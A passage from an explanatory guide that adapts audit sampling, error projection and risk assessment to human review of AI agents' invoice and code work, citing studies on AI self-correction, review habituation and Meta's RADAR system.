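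The calculation changes when some of the evidence suggests a material error. *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* (2010), a later paper on belief functions, treats the AICPA's formula as a way to combine different items of evidence. Suppose the evidence so far gives 95% support to "not materially wrong". The reviewer then learns that the agent took far more steps than usual, and decides that this gives 30% support to "materially wrong". The standard rule for combining belief functions removes the contradictory part, 0.95 × 0.30, and rescales the rest, which raises the plausibility of a material error from 5% to 7%.

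Belief functions suit a reviewer who has a new agent with no track record. But somebody still has to decide that an unusual number of steps should count for 30% rather than 10%. A plausibility of 5% also doesn't mean that five batches in 100 will be wrong. The combining rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so it too would give misleading results if two AI reviewers had the same blind spot.

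### The case for keeping the formula

Defenders of the audit risk model reply that it is an aid to planning. Buckless reports that Cushing and Loebbecke, and Kinney in a 1983 paper, considered it useful for planning an audit but unsuitable for evaluating the results. In a 1984 response, Kinney adds that the formula shows which factors matter and in which direction each should change the work. Also, an auditor who strongly expected a material error would estimate its size or ask the company to correct it rather than rely on a clean sample.

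Kinney had heard of a firm that avoided the formula because the samples were too large, but he had never heard critics say they avoided it because they wanted larger samples.

Some evidence suggests that auditors don't follow the formula literally. In Buckless's experiment, audit managers combined the risks more by adding than by multiplying, and achieved a lower audit risk than the formula implied. Software that calculates a sample size for each batch of agent work won't include that safety margin unless someone builds it in.

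Leslie had already answered the planning argument. He argued that a plan should aim at the same quantity the auditor will use to judge the result, because otherwise the auditor finishes the planned work and assumes it achieved its objective.

For the invoice batch, the formula's defenders have the better case, because the Bayesian calculation adds only 11 selections to a sample of 93, a small change compared with the uncertainty from having only 20 past batches. Leslie's argument is stronger for a new agent with poor checks. If the batch has an 80% chance of being wrong, the reviewer could follow the formula exactly and one in five accepted batches would still be wrong.

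### Practical repairs

The simplest fix, and the one Kinney preferred, is to estimate inherent and control risk together. For the invoice batch, that means setting the combined risk at 20%, the share of past batches that were still wrong after the checks, as long as the agent and the checks stay the same.

If the reviewer can tell easy batches from hard ones in advance, perhaps because the hard ones contain many scanned invoices, it helps to calculate a separate sample size for each type. In the example with easy and hard batches, the formula requires 169 selections for a hard batch and none for an easy one. With the minimum of 20 for easy batches, the average is about 95 selections per batch, compared with 93 when the reviewer treats all batches alike, and audit risk falls from 8% to about 3%.

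A team with several automated checks should run them all on the same test errors and count the errors that every check misses. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20 of 100 errors, and ten of those are the same errors. The team should use the 10% it observed instead of multiplying 20% by 20%, which gives 4% and assumes the reviewers miss errors independently. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate runs from about 5% to 18%, so even the lower end is above 4%.

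The team can also reduce the overlap by giving the checks different evidence. Two AI models that read the same blurred invoice may both mistake a 3 for an 8. Software that compares the ledger with the supplier's statement doesn't read the invoice, so the blur can't affect it.

Finally, the reviewer can set the 5% target for accepted work instead of for all batches, and use the larger samples in the last column of the table. Above some level of risk, sampling stops making sense. If a batch has an 80% chance of being materially wrong, reviewing the 289 selections would take about 24 hours, and the reviewer would probably reject the batch anyway. It makes more sense to send the batch back first, correct the agent's instructions or add a check, and review the new version.

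## Evaluating the errors found and deciding whether to accept the work

Suppose the reviewer finds one error in the 93 selections from the invoice batch. The agent posted an invoice at $2,000, but the correct amount is $1,500 because the second page gives a 25% discount. The four largest invoices, which the reviewer examined in full, are correct. The $500 error is small relative to the $10 million batch, but the reviewer has seen only about 2% of the invoices and has to work out what the error implies about the rest.

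### From one error to an upper limit

Auditors begin by listing the errors they find. PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the standard on evaluating audit results, requires the list to include the auditor's best estimate of the total error in the accounts tested, not just the amounts found. FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025) distinguishes between factual errors, which are not in doubt; judgmental errors, where the auditor considers a manager's choice unreasonable; and projected errors, which the auditor estimates from a sample. The $500 is a factual error. It is far below the $10,000 threshold for clearly trivial errors, but the reviewer can't leave it off the list until they have projected it to the whole batch.

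Each selected dollar stands for an interval of $10,000,000 ÷ 93, or $107,527. The invoice is wrong by 25% of its posted amount, a share that the AICPA calls the tainting. The projected error is:

25% × $107,527 ≈ $26,900

An error in an invoice larger than the interval counts at its actual amount, because such an invoice is certain to be selected. If one of the four largest invoices had been overstated by $20,000, the reviewer would add $20,000.

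Under *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator IAASA's version of the international sampling standard, the reviewer also has to treat a selected invoice as an error if its original document is missing and no other test can substitute for checking it. One such invoice would count as 100% wrong and project to an error of $107,527.

The projection is only a best estimate, so the reviewer adds an allowance for sampling risk. The AICPA method starts with the error that could be present even if the sample were clean, which is the interval multiplied by the reliability factor for a 25% risk:

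1.386 × $107,527 ≈ $149,100

To account for the error found, the reviewer multiplies the projected $26,900 by 1.306, the amount by which the factor rises when a sample contains one error instead of none. This gives about $35,100, so the upper limit on the overstatement is $149,100 + $35,100, or about $184,200. If the batch were overstated by more than that, a sample would contain this little error at most about 25% of the time.

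Most of this $149,100 limit allows for worse errors that the sample could have missed, such as invoices the agent made up. Discount errors like this one are unlikely to total that much. If the batch contained $150,000 of them, they would affect $600,000 of invoices, and the sample should have included five or six. The chance of finding one or none would be about 2%.

### Between the two limits

The upper limit is above the $150,000 performance materiality but below the $200,000 overall materiality. The reviewer planned the sample to show that the error was below $150,000, but it hasn't shown that.

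The batch should not be accepted just because the upper limit of $184,200 is below the finance director's $200,000 reserve. The remaining $15,800 has to cover everything the sample can't measure, including errors the reviewer failed to recognise. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of errors, the upper limit becomes $184,200 ÷ 0.70, or about $263,000.

In an example in the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor who can tolerate $50,000 of error projects $10,000 and may be reasonably assured that the account is acceptable. That projected error is 20% of the tolerable amount, yet the invoice batch failed at 18%. The example assumes a sample large enough for the errors the auditor expected, while the batch's 93 selections were enough only if there were no errors. With 124 selections, the number needed if the reviewer had expected $30,000 of error, the same mistake would have given an upper limit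 of about $138,100, and the batch would have passed.

Many harmless batches will therefore fail if the sample is planned for no errors. If this batch contains only $30,000 of discount errors, the sample has a 67% chance of including at least one.

Correcting the one invoice removes $500 and lowers the upper limit to about $183,700. The rest of the projected error is an estimate for unexamined invoices. Reducing the batch total by the full projected $26,900 would still leave a limit of about $157,300, and nobody would know which budget categories to reduce. IAASA cautions that a projection may not be good enough to determine an amount to record.

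### Why auditors may rarely call an error a one-off

The easiest way to make the batch pass is to call the discount a special case, correct it and treat the rest of the sample as error-free. The upper limit then falls to $149,100, just below the $150,000 threshold.

IAASA allows an auditor to treat an error as isolated only in "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must do additional tests and be highly certain that the error doesn't affect the remaining items. Even then, the error counts toward the total if nobody corrects it. The PCAOB also says an auditor can't assume an error is isolated.

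This strictness makes sense because almost any error looks unique if someone describes it in enough detail. Suppose a batch contains $150,000 of made-up invoices, each with a different explanation. A reviewer who insists on a clean sample accepts the batch about 25% of the time. One who explains away a single error accepts it about 59% of the time, and one who explains away every error always accepts it.

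Elder and Allen (1998), in *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors*, examined files from three large firms and found that auditors often ignored the rule and did not project the errors in their samples. Their most common reason was that the error was immaterial, which is like comparing the $500 with the trivial threshold and never projecting it. For large errors, they sometimes argued that the problem was confined to one part of the accounts.

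Practice seems to have improved since then. *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling* (Durney, Elder and Glover, 2014) studied 160 samples at one large firm and found bigger samples, fewer errors and better evaluation of errors than earlier research had.

Auditors also differ in whether they treat an error as isolated. In *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions* (1997), 141 auditors considered six errors. Those with more relevant experience or from firms with more structured methods were more likely to project the errors rather than treat them as isolated. The level of control risk made no difference, which is odd because weak controls make it more likely that similar errors went uncaught elsewhere.

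Isolating some errors can be reasonable. Wheeler, Dusenbury and Reimers (1997) used simulations to show that leaving out errors known not to recur can make an estimate more precise, though it also biases the estimate. Precision improves only under certain conditions, and the reviewer has to know that the error won't recur.

If an agent misses a discount on an invoice, the reviewer can check whether the error is a one-off by having the agent post the same invoice ten times in a test ledger. If it misses the discount every time, it will probably miss similar discounts elsewhere. If it misses the discount once, the mistake is random but could affect a tenth of similar invoices. Neither result supports calling the error a one-off. An error is more plausibly a one-off if a network failure cut off one file and the logs show that every other file arrived complete.

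### Finding the cause and revising the risks

Auditors have to investigate the cause of every error in a sample. The PCAOB tells them to consider, for example, whether it came from carelessness or misunderstood instructions. The cause matters more when an agent does the work, because the same model, with the same instructions, handles all 4,000 invoices, whereas a clerk who misreads discounts affects only their own share.

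Some misreadings repeat by their nature. *MBABench-2.0* describes agents that paid employees a full monthly salary twice a month, which doubles the payroll in every month of the spreadsheet. Fixed software can fail just as consistently. In one test by Theodoro and Theodoro, a set of accounting rules couldn't read delivery dates with the month written as a word, so it missed all 15 defects that depended on those dates. A rule written for that format could find all 15.

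When errors share a feature, such as a location or type of transaction, IAASA suggests that the auditor may identify and test every item with that feature. *Investigating Error Projection Among State Auditors* (2003) found that auditors tend to treat systematic errors as a sign of more errors. For the invoice batch, the reviewer searches the text of the original documents for discounts that appear after the first page. Suppose the search finds 60 invoices, posted at $120,000 in total and overstated by $30,000. The reviewer now knows the exact overstatement from this cause and can correct each invoice.

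The cause may also show that the earlier risk estimates were too low. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors must raise their estimates if errors are larger or more frequent than those estimates imply. One $500 error doesn't contradict an inherent risk of 40%, which already assumes that the agent often gets things wrong. But suppose the reviewer finds that the automated checks also read only the first page. They would miss every discount on a later page, so control risk for this kind of error is 100% instead of 50%. The acceptable detection risk then falls from 25% to 12.5%.

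At a 12.5% risk, the same sample gives an upper limit of about $264,700, well above overall materiality. Applying the higher control risk to the whole batch is cautious, since the checks may still catch other errors. But a reviewer who accepted the batch based on the $184,200 figure would be relying on a control risk that the error gave them reason to doubt.

### Extend, search, redo or reject

The reviewer has four main choices. The figures below use the original 25% risk.

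| Choice | Extra work | Best result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sample | 93 more selections, about seven hours | Upper limit falls to about $92,100 | A second chance makes it easier for a bad batch to pass |
| Search for the cause | A search and 60 invoices, about five hours | Every discount error corrected | Errors with other causes remain |
| Have the agent redo the batch | A new sample of at least 93 | The cause is gone from the whole batch | The agent may make new errors |
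| Reject the batch | None for the reviewer | No bad batch accepted | The batch may be good enough for the budget |

To extend the sample, the AICPA suggests halving the interval and keeping the same random start, so that the new sample includes the old one. However, extending only after a bad result raises the chance of accepting a bad batch. If a batch contains $150,000 of made-up invoices and the reviewer can double the sample after finding one of them, the chance of accepting the batch rises from about 25% to about 33%. With the original estimates, audit risk would rise from 5% to 6.6%.

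The AICPA also allows auditors to rely more on other tests. If the reviewer compares the ledger with suppliers' statements and thinks this would miss a material error half the time, the acceptable risk for the sample doubles from 25% to 50%. The upper limit then falls to about $101,000. This is reasonable if the reviewer has evidence for that miss rate, but a reviewer could easily choose whatever rate makes the batch pass.

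Searching for the cause is a good first step here because it is quick and lets the reviewer correct known errors. It isn't enough alone, since most of the $184,200 comes from errors unrelated to discounts. The reviewer therefore corrects the 60 invoices and examines 93 more selections. If none of the 186 selections has an error outside the corrected group, the upper limit for the rest of the batch is about $111,800, even at the stricter 12.5% risk, and the reviewer can accept the corrected batch.

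If the second sample reveals errors with several unrelated causes, the reviewer should stop and reject the batch or have it redone. Searching for each cause separately would take longer, and new causes would probably keep appearing.

Before the final comparison, auditors check that their limits are still right. If the director has spent $60,000 of the reserve, the overall limit falls to $140,000, and the reviewer has to lower the performance limit too.

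### Having the same agent correct its work

When managers correct an account at the auditor's request, the FRC requires the auditor to do further tests for remaining errors. The PCAOB warns auditors about selective correction, in which managers fix the errors that make profits look too low and leave the others. An agent told to remove overstatements could similarly leave every understatement in place.

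Whether the corrected batch needs a new sample depends on what the agent changed. If software compares the two versions of the ledger and finds that only the 60 discount invoices differ, the original sample still covers the other 3,940, and the reviewer only needs to check the 60 changes. If the agent posts the whole batch again, the result is new work and needs a new random sample. The reviewer can't rely on the old selections, because someone may have told the agent about the errors in them.

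A second attempt can also fail at a task that the first completed correctly. In the bookkeeping tests by Benchek and colleagues, Muse-Spark-1.1 completed 21.5% of tasks correctly at least once in eight attempts, far more than any model completed correctly in all eight.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad batch passes by luck. If every new version still contains $150,000 of made-up invoices, and the reviewer takes a new sample of 93 each time, there is a 58% chance that at least one of three versions passes. To keep the total risk at 25% over two attempts, the reviewer would need about 134 selections per attempt.

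Simply telling an agent to check its own work can add more errors than it removes. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two correction methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on difficult questions. The better method corrected 47.1% of the wrong answers but made 4.5% of the right ones wrong. If an agent with those rates rechecked a batch of 4,000 invoices, 120 of them wrong, it would correct about 57 and introduce errors in about 175 others, leaving 238 wrong. Rechecking would reduce the number of errors only if more than about 9% of the invoices were wrong at the start.

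Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and invoices are easier than those questions, but newer models still introduce errors when they review their own work. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether faults in a simulation should change a recommendation, then reviewed their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and added 10 errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and added 15.

Agents recover from many errors while they work. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents operating computers and websites. The agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of other types, although some types may be easier to fix.

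Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some, about the same as the 20.6% they completed when they recovered from none. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a batch is nearly acceptable just because the agent has fixed some of its mistakes.

Models also have particular trouble noticing their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors in their own output and in text from someone else. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3%, so the models often had the ability to fix the error but didn't use it.

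*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that agents similarly rejected a wrong claim more often when it appeared to come from an external source than when it was part of their own reasoning. Telling them to distrust themselves didn't have this effect. A reviewer could therefore start a new session and present the faulty postings as another clerk's work.

Giving the agent a narrower job also helps. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. A reviewer who gives the agent the list of 60 invoices and the discount rule has already detected and located the errors. The paper also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder for them to correct. If so, a better model may still need someone to explain the rule it misunderstood.

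### Updating the record for the next batch

The FRC requires auditors to document the threshold below which they treat errors as clearly trivial, every error on their list, whether it was corrected, and why they consider the uncorrected errors material or immaterial. A reviewer of an agent's work should also record the model version, the instructions, the cause of each error and the checks that missed it.

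The record should describe the batch as it stood after the checks but before the reviewer's corrections. Otherwise, the agent's record would improve every time the reviewer caught a mistake. To update inherent risk separately, the finance team has to add back the errors that the checks caught and logged.

Four of the 20 earlier batches were still materially wrong after the checks. The new batch probably wasn't, since the search found only $30,000 of errors and the extended sample found no others. Counting it as sound lowers the combined risk from 20% to 4/21, or 19%, and the next sample size would be 90. If later supplier statements show more than $150,000 of errors, the combined risk rises to 5/21, or 24%, and the next sample size would be 105.

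These figures apply only if the agent and the checks stay the same, but the team now has good reason to change both. It can add a check for discounts and tell the agent to read every page, then test the new version on the 60 corrected invoices. Until it passes, the reviewer should examine every invoice with a discount on a later page.

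## Whether risk ratings change how much people check

After the discount errors, the reviewer may rate the next invoice batch as riskier. A higher rating helps the finance director only if the reviewer checks more of the batch or checks it differently. Since the 1980s, researchers have compared auditors' risk ratings with their planned tests, and several found that the ratings made little difference to the planned tests.

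### Audits that hardly changed with risk

Luo (2011) reviews much of this research in *Are Audit Programs Responsive to Audit Risk?* In an early example, Bedard (1989) studied audit files to see why auditors changed their planned tests. Auditors most often cited the quality of a company's controls and good results in past audits, but the changes were not significantly related to inherent risk.

Mock and Wright (1993) compared planned tests with risks to the whole company and to individual accounts. The types of test had no significant link to either kind of risk. The amount of testing was higher where certain risk factors were high, especially the number of errors in earlier years, but it didn't rise or fall with changes in a client's risk. In a 1999 follow-up, they found that the types of test shifted with some changes in risk, but the amount of testing still followed the previous year's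 amount more closely than it followed risk.

Luo also counts a 1996 Dutch study by Quadackers and colleagues as evidence that audit plans are static, but the study's results were mixed. It covered only eight clients of four audit firms. Plans differed substantially between clients but less from year to year. Only two clients' plans changed over time, and those clients had the most changes in their risk factors.

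Luo's own data came from 10 Chinese audit firms and 113 of their clients, mostly manufacturers, for the 2007 financial year. The firms rated each client's risk from 1 to 9, and Luo compared clients rated above 3 with the rest. For riskier clients, the firms didn't change their procedures or spend more hours on sales or inventory, the two areas Luo examined. They also gave junior staff a larger share of the work, although the standards call for more experienced staff when risk is high.

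The firms did tighten their limits for riskier clients, recording errors and requiring corrections at smaller amounts. The ratings affected how the firms treated errors but not how they looked for them. The reviewer of the invoice batch would do much the same by lowering performance materiality from $150,000 to $100,000 but still checking 93 selections instead of the 139 that the lower limit requires.

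### Audits that did respond

Other studies found that auditors responded more clearly to risk. SAS 82, a US standard, required auditors to identify and document risk factors for fraud. A study published in 2005 followed 202 clients of three large firms for two years after the standard came out. Auditors changed their tests or staffing in response to fraud risk in 20% of audits in the first year and 31% in the second. The number and type of risk factors they had documented helped predict how much they tested, whom they assigned and which procedures they added or dropped.

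Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen (2008), in *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing*, used the working papers from 78 audits by one office of a Big 4 firm between 1996 and 1999. They looked only at revenue, which the firm's partners considered especially risky. The auditors had rated inherent risk and control risk as low, medium or high. Blay and colleagues measured the hours spent on revenue, the share of testing done at the end of the year, and how independent the evidence was of the company's managers. A bank's letter sent directly to the auditor, for example, scored as more independent than a reconciliation prepared by the company.

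Auditors gathered more independent evidence when inherent risk was higher, and spent a larger share of the audit's hours on revenue when control risk was higher. In the paper's tables, each step up in control risk went with an extra 3.9% of total audit hours spent on revenue, compared with an average of 8.2%. That would be a large response, but the paper's text and tables give different figures. For instance, the tables link inherent risk on its own to more hours, while the text reports no such link. The two main findings appear in both the text and the tables, so they are safer to rely on than the size of the effects.

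Blay and colleagues also multiplied the two ratings into a combined score, as the audit risk formula does. The combined score was not significantly linked to the kind of evidence, even though inherent risk alone was. A reviewer who uses a combined estimate to set the sample size should therefore keep the separate ratings too, because a careless agent and weak checks may need different tests.

*Gauging risk assessment and response processes* (Albring, Beasley and Watts, Journal of Accountancy, 2020) describes a more recent survey, with 83 responses from experienced auditors at 21 firms, each about one recent audit. The auditors described up to two risks each, including fraud risks and other significant risks, and 41% said they had changed their overall approach in response to risks. They mostly changed who did the work rather than which procedures they used. They were more likely to add unpredictable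 tests for fraud risks and experienced staff for other risks.

The auditors tested the accounts directly for 154 of 156 risks, so they rarely ignored a risk they had identified. But they chose which risks to describe and reported their own responses from memory, which probably makes the results look better than a search of their files would.

### Why the studies disagree

Some studies examined whether riskier clients get more testing, and others whether testing changes when a client's risk changes. These questions can have very different answers, as they did in Mock and Wright's 1993 study. An auditor who already tests a risky account heavily may be right to repeat last year's plan if the risk hasn't changed. Almost all the risks in the survey by Albring and colleagues had come up in the previous year's audit, so some of the 59% who kept their approach may already have been addressing them.

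Auditors can also respond to risk by changing the kind of testing or the people who do it. A study that counts only hours would miss the shift to more independent evidence that Blay and colleagues found. But this can't explain Luo's result, because Luo looked at procedures and staffing as well as hours.

Coarse ratings make any response harder to detect. In the audits that Blay and colleagues studied, the median rating was "low" for both risks. Luo's nine-point scale was hardly better, because few clients scored above 7, and audit partners said they turned away very high-risk clients. Still, Blay and colleagues found a response using only three ratings, so coarse ratings are at most part of the explanation.

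Results may also depend on which risks a study measures. Mock, Fukukawa and Wright point out in *Client Risk Factors and Audit Resource Allocation Decisions* that earlier studies used individual client risks, whereas auditing standards describe broad categories. An auditor may add tests because several related risks are high, even if no single risk has a clear effect.

A firm that tests heavily everywhere may not need to respond to risk ratings. Suppose a reviewer always takes 150 selections from a $10 million invoice batch, with a performance materiality of $150,000. Audit risk then stays at or below 5% until the combined inherent and control risk exceeds about 47%. Below that level, the reviewer could ignore the ratings without accepting too much risk, but would waste time on the safest batches.

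The formula also gives a smaller increase than people might expect. Doubling the combined risk adds only 46 selections, so a sample of 93 grows by half. If selecting and checking invoices takes half of the total review time, the whole review grows by about a quarter. A study of a few dozen audits of very different companies could easily miss an increase of that size.

Luo's data are newer than those of Blay and colleagues but show less response to risk, so differences between periods explain less than they seem to. A requirement to assess a particular risk may affect testing more than the year does. In an experiment by Zimbelman (1997), auditors who had to assess fraud risk separately planned more testing when they thought the risk was high. This is consistent with the audit files from after SAS 82, but an experiment and a set of files from large firms don't prove that the requirement would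 work everywhere.

All these studies assume that the ratings are worth following, which isn't certain. The firms in Luo's data found similar numbers of errors at high-risk and low-risk clients. Luo notes that Waller's 1993 study also found little association between auditors' inherent risk ratings and the errors they later found. The firms in Luo's data may have missed more errors at the riskier clients, or their ratings may have been wrong. If the ratings are mostly noise, an auditor who ignores them does little harm.

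### Why auditors might ignore a higher rating

The best-supported explanation is that auditors copy last year's plan, because Mock and Wright found that the amount of testing closely followed the previous year's. Beasley wondered whether auditors had been "lulled into their routine approach" because the same risks kept appearing without causing trouble. In another experiment that Luo reviews, Glover and colleagues (2000) gave auditors unexpected changes in the accounts that suggested a higher risk, and many were reluctant to revise their plans. Habit or confidence in the existing plan could explain that reluctance.

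A reviewer of agent work can copy an old plan just as easily, for instance by still checking 93 selections after the team has replaced the model.

The evidence about fee pressure is less direct. In an experiment by Bierstaker and Wright (2004), auditors budgeted more hours and tests for higher risks only if the partner in charge preferred an effective audit to an efficient one. This shows that pressure to save time can cancel the effect of a risk rating, though the experiment varied the partner's preference, not the fee. A team leader who praises fast reviews could have the same effect on people who check an agent's work.

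Auditors may also notice a risk without knowing which test would address it. The auditors in Zimbelman's experiment responded to fraud risk by doing more of the same tests, which is a weak response if those tests can't detect the fraud. Wright and Bedard (2000) found that auditors who focused more on what errors might have occurred tended to plan more effective tests. Neither result shows how often not knowing the right test is the main problem. It is still sensible for a reviewer to write the suspected error next to the rating, because "high risk" doesn't suggest a particular test the way "discounts on later pages" does.

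The clearest evidence that auditors spend hours in the wrong place comes from an experiment on inspections. Regulators inspect audit firms' work, and auditors can often guess which accounts the inspectors will examine. In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*, Detzen, Gold and Wright asked 182 experienced auditors to plan an audit and varied how likely inspectors were to examine one account. When inspection of that account was more likely, the auditors planned more hours for it and fewer for the others, even if the others had a high risk of error.

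Detzen and colleagues varied the inspection risk themselves, so they can conclude that it caused the shift, which researchers studying audit files usually can't do. But the auditors were planning a hypothetical audit and might be more careful with a real client. The result explains misdirected effort better than it explains plans that never change. If the finance director always asks about the four largest invoices, the reviewer has a similar reason to spend too much time on them and too little on scanned invoices.

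### Does riskier AI-written code get more review?

Software is the only kind of agent work with much public data on how people review it. Most of the data come from GitHub, a site where programmers propose, discuss and merge code changes. The data include comments and the time until a change is merged or closed, but not how long anyone spent reading it. The time until a change is merged doesn't measure reading time, because a change can wait all weekend and then get two minutes of attention.

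In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes by five AI agents and identified 1,293 related to security, such as fixes to login code. A mistake in a security change could do serious harm, so these changes are a rough test of whether reviewers respond to risk.

| Measure | Security changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average comments | 2.5 | 1.0 |
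| Median time until closed | 3.9 hours | 7 minutes |
| Average lines added or deleted | 5,301 | 1,556 |
| Median time until closed, longest descriptions only | 16.5 hours | 5.7 hours |

Security changes received more comments than other changes, but they were also more than three times as large. Dividing the average number of comments by the average size gives about 0.5 comments per thousand lines for security changes and 0.6 for the others. A few huge changes can distort these averages, but the comparison gives no sign that reviewers commented more per line on security code.

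The last row is better evidence of extra care because it compares only changes with descriptions of more than 69 words. In that group, security changes still took almost three times as long to close as other changes. Among changes with shorter descriptions, both kinds closed within minutes. But description length is a poor measure of a change's size, so size could explain some of the remaining difference.

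Some of the other differences don't match the likely harm well. New security features took a median of 10 hours to close, while changes to security settings and compliance took less than one hour. A single wrong setting can expose a whole database, so a quick decision doesn't necessarily mean the risk is low.

Larger changes also generally get more discussion. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, added up the reviews and comments on each of 33,707 changes by agents and found a correlation of about 0.6 between this total and size. The totals included bot messages, but excluding them hardly affected which changes counted as the most demanding. A model using only size predicted the demanding changes well among later changes, but much less well in projects it had not been trained on. Some of the link therefore seems to depend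 on the project, and a team can't assume that its own reviewers follow the same pattern.

People merged 28.3% of the changes within a minute. These were smaller than the rest and less likely to touch critical configuration files (7.1% compared with 18.4%), so people were sorting by risk to some extent. But nearly 700 of the quick merges still touched critical files. Some people may have read the code in another tool before submitting it, which GitHub wouldn't record.

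*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports another sign of sorting. Among projects that merged some changes without review, people skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of agents' reorganisations of existing code and 25% of agents' bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rate varied only between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose which agent changes to review by how risky they seem.

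If so, the projects may be wrong about tests, since edits to existing tests belong on the list of work to examine every time. New tests are usually less risky, but the figures don't separate them from edits.

### Why the comment counts conflict

Studies differ on whether agents' code gets more discussion than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found that half of agents' changes had no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes by four of five agents received more comments on average than changes by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

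The mix of agents could explain some of the conflict. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), changes by GitHub's Copilot received an average of 2.56 comments, while 98.2% of changes by OpenAI's Codex received none. The kind of task made little difference for Codex. An average across agents therefore depends heavily on which ones a study includes. The gap doesn't show that reviewers trust Codex more, because people use the two products differently.

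Comments are also a poor measure of checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* classified people's comments on agents' changes and found that 28% were instructions to AI agents, such as to fix a formatting error. It counted remarks as brief as "thanks" as human review. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment.

Even the direction of a trend can depend on how researchers define review. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40% of agents' changes had been examined only by the person who started the agent. If the agent is treated as the author, that person is an independent reviewer, and independent review is more common for agents' code than for people's code. It is much less common if the agent is treated as a tool, because that person is then checking their own work.

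Reviewers may also check less as they get used to an agent. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code in the first seven months of 2025. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79, and they approved more of the changes. The typical size of the changes stayed about the same. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the effect of experience remained after accounting for size.

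Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality over time. If the agents improved, fewer comments could be a reasonable response to lower risk. But the reviewers would then have been relying on a general impression of the agent rather than on the risk of each change.

Agarwal and colleagues report what seems to be the opposite trend. The share of agents' merged changes that no human reviewed fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. The two trends could both be real if projects are reviewing more of the agents' changes while experienced reviewers examine each one less closely.

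### An explicit risk score at Meta

Meta has gone further than most companies in linking review to a risk score. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that lets some code changes go ahead without human review. A model scores each change by how likely it is to cause a serious failure in live use. RADAR also applies fixed rules and has an AI reviewer read the code.

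The limits depend on who or what wrote the code. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify. For AI-written changes, the limit is usually the safest 20%, rising to 50% for approved types of routine task. Each of these types needs a 60-day record with no serious failures and few reversals. Meta also excludes tasks with certain words in their names, such as "test", to prevent unreviewed changes to its testing systems.

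RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000. Programmers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and serious failures were one-fiftieth as common. These figures suggest that the scores separate safer changes from riskier ones, which Waller found little sign of in auditors' ratings. They don't show that RADAR reviews as well as a person would, because it picks changes that look safe.

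At Meta, a risk score changes whether a person checks the work. Adams and colleagues hope that this frees reviewers to concentrate on risky changes, but they don't report how much time people spent at each level of risk. The GitHub studies don't compare reading time with a risk rating made before the review either. Several of them also use the same collection of changes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. There is too little data to tell whether people who rate agent work as riskier then check it more carefully.

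### Testing a team's own ratings

A team can use a spreadsheet to find out whether risk ratings change how much it checks. Before each review, someone records the risk rating and the reason for it. Afterward, the reviewer records the hours spent, the number of items examined and any special tests. The rating has to come first because a reviewer who has already spent two hours on a batch may be tempted to call it low risk.

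Suppose the finance team rates its $10 million invoice batches as low, medium or high risk, which correspond to combined inherent and control risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. The formula requires samples of 47, 93 and 139, which take roughly 4, 7 and 11 hours to check. The records show that reviewers checked 93 selections for every batch.

| Rating | Hours the formula implies | Hours recorded | Resulting audit risk |
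|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 7 | 2.5% |
| Medium | 7 | 7 | 5% |
| High | 11 | 7 | 9.9% |

The team spends 21 hours checking one batch of each kind, only an hour less than the formula implies. The total is therefore about right, but the team accepts materially wrong high-risk batches almost twice as often as the finance director wants.

The comparison should be between similar jobs. A code team could compare changes of about the same length, since large changes take longer to read whatever their risk. It could also compare batches checked by the same person, in case the slowest reviewer gets all the risky ones. With only a few batches at each rating, a difference in hours could be luck. To check this, the team can shuffle the ratings among the batches a thousand times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. If that happens in 200 of the shuffles, the team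 can't yet conclude that the ratings change how much people check.

Equal hours on high-risk and low-risk batches aren't always a problem. The reviewer may have given the high-risk batches to a specialist or compared them with suppliers' statements, so the records need to include special tests. The team can also look for habits found in auditors. If the sample size is the same as the last batch's even after a model update, someone is probably copying the old plan. If hours rise mainly for batches that a manager plans to look at, the reviewers may be responding to the manager instead of the risk.

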